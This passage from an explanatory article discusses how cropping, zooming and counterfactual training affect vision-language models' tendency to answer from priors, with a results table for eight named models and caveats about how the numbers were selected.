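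Training a model to be less sure when a picture is blurred could also make it less useful on other poor pictures. If it learned to distrust its prior whenever a picture is poor, it would no longer offer its best guess about a dark photograph. The typical pictures in this test were clear, so the scores on them don't measure this effect.

Training on counterfactual pictures had a larger effect in *Seeing or Knowing?*, especially on colour questions. The training also included questions with an instruction to ignore the picture. Without them, the model might learn to answer from the picture even when the question is about bananas in general.

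### Cropping and zooming

Cropping and zooming address weak evidence directly. A fifth leg that covers five patches in the full picture may cover fifty in an enlargement.

Sun and colleagues tested ready-made views by adding a crop or an enlarged panel of the relevant region to counterfactual pictures and asking the same questions. The table shows each model's result with the better of the two views, in points. Choosing the better view after seeing the results makes them look somewhat too good.

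| Model | Better view | Change in accuracy | Change in bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 | crop | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | crop | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | crop | −5.7 | −2.8 |

With the crop, InternVL3.5-38B gave fewer typical answers but also fewer correct ones, and unclear or unrelated answers rose by 8.5 points, so a lower bias rate does not prove that the model perceived the image more accurately.

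The effect also depended on the kind of question. Averaged over all eight models, crops raised accuracy on altered everyday objects by 4.4 points. On counting questions, the zoomed view lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and the crop lowered it further. Enlarging a leg makes it easier to see, but the model still has to count all the legs.

Showing the ordinary picture next to the altered one worked better. Seven of the eight models improved, with gains of 7.8 points for GPT-5 and 11.4 for Gemma-3-27B, while Gemma-3-12B lost 8.0. The ordinary picture lets the model compare the altered part directly, but no such picture is available outside a test.

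Sun and colleagues placed the crops around regions they already knew to be relevant. A model that has to find the region itself would probably gain less. They report the effect of the views only for counterfactual pictures, so we don't know whether the views reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. A tight crop could well do so, because it can cut away the rest of the animal, which is the context that makes the typical answer a good guess when a leg is hidden.
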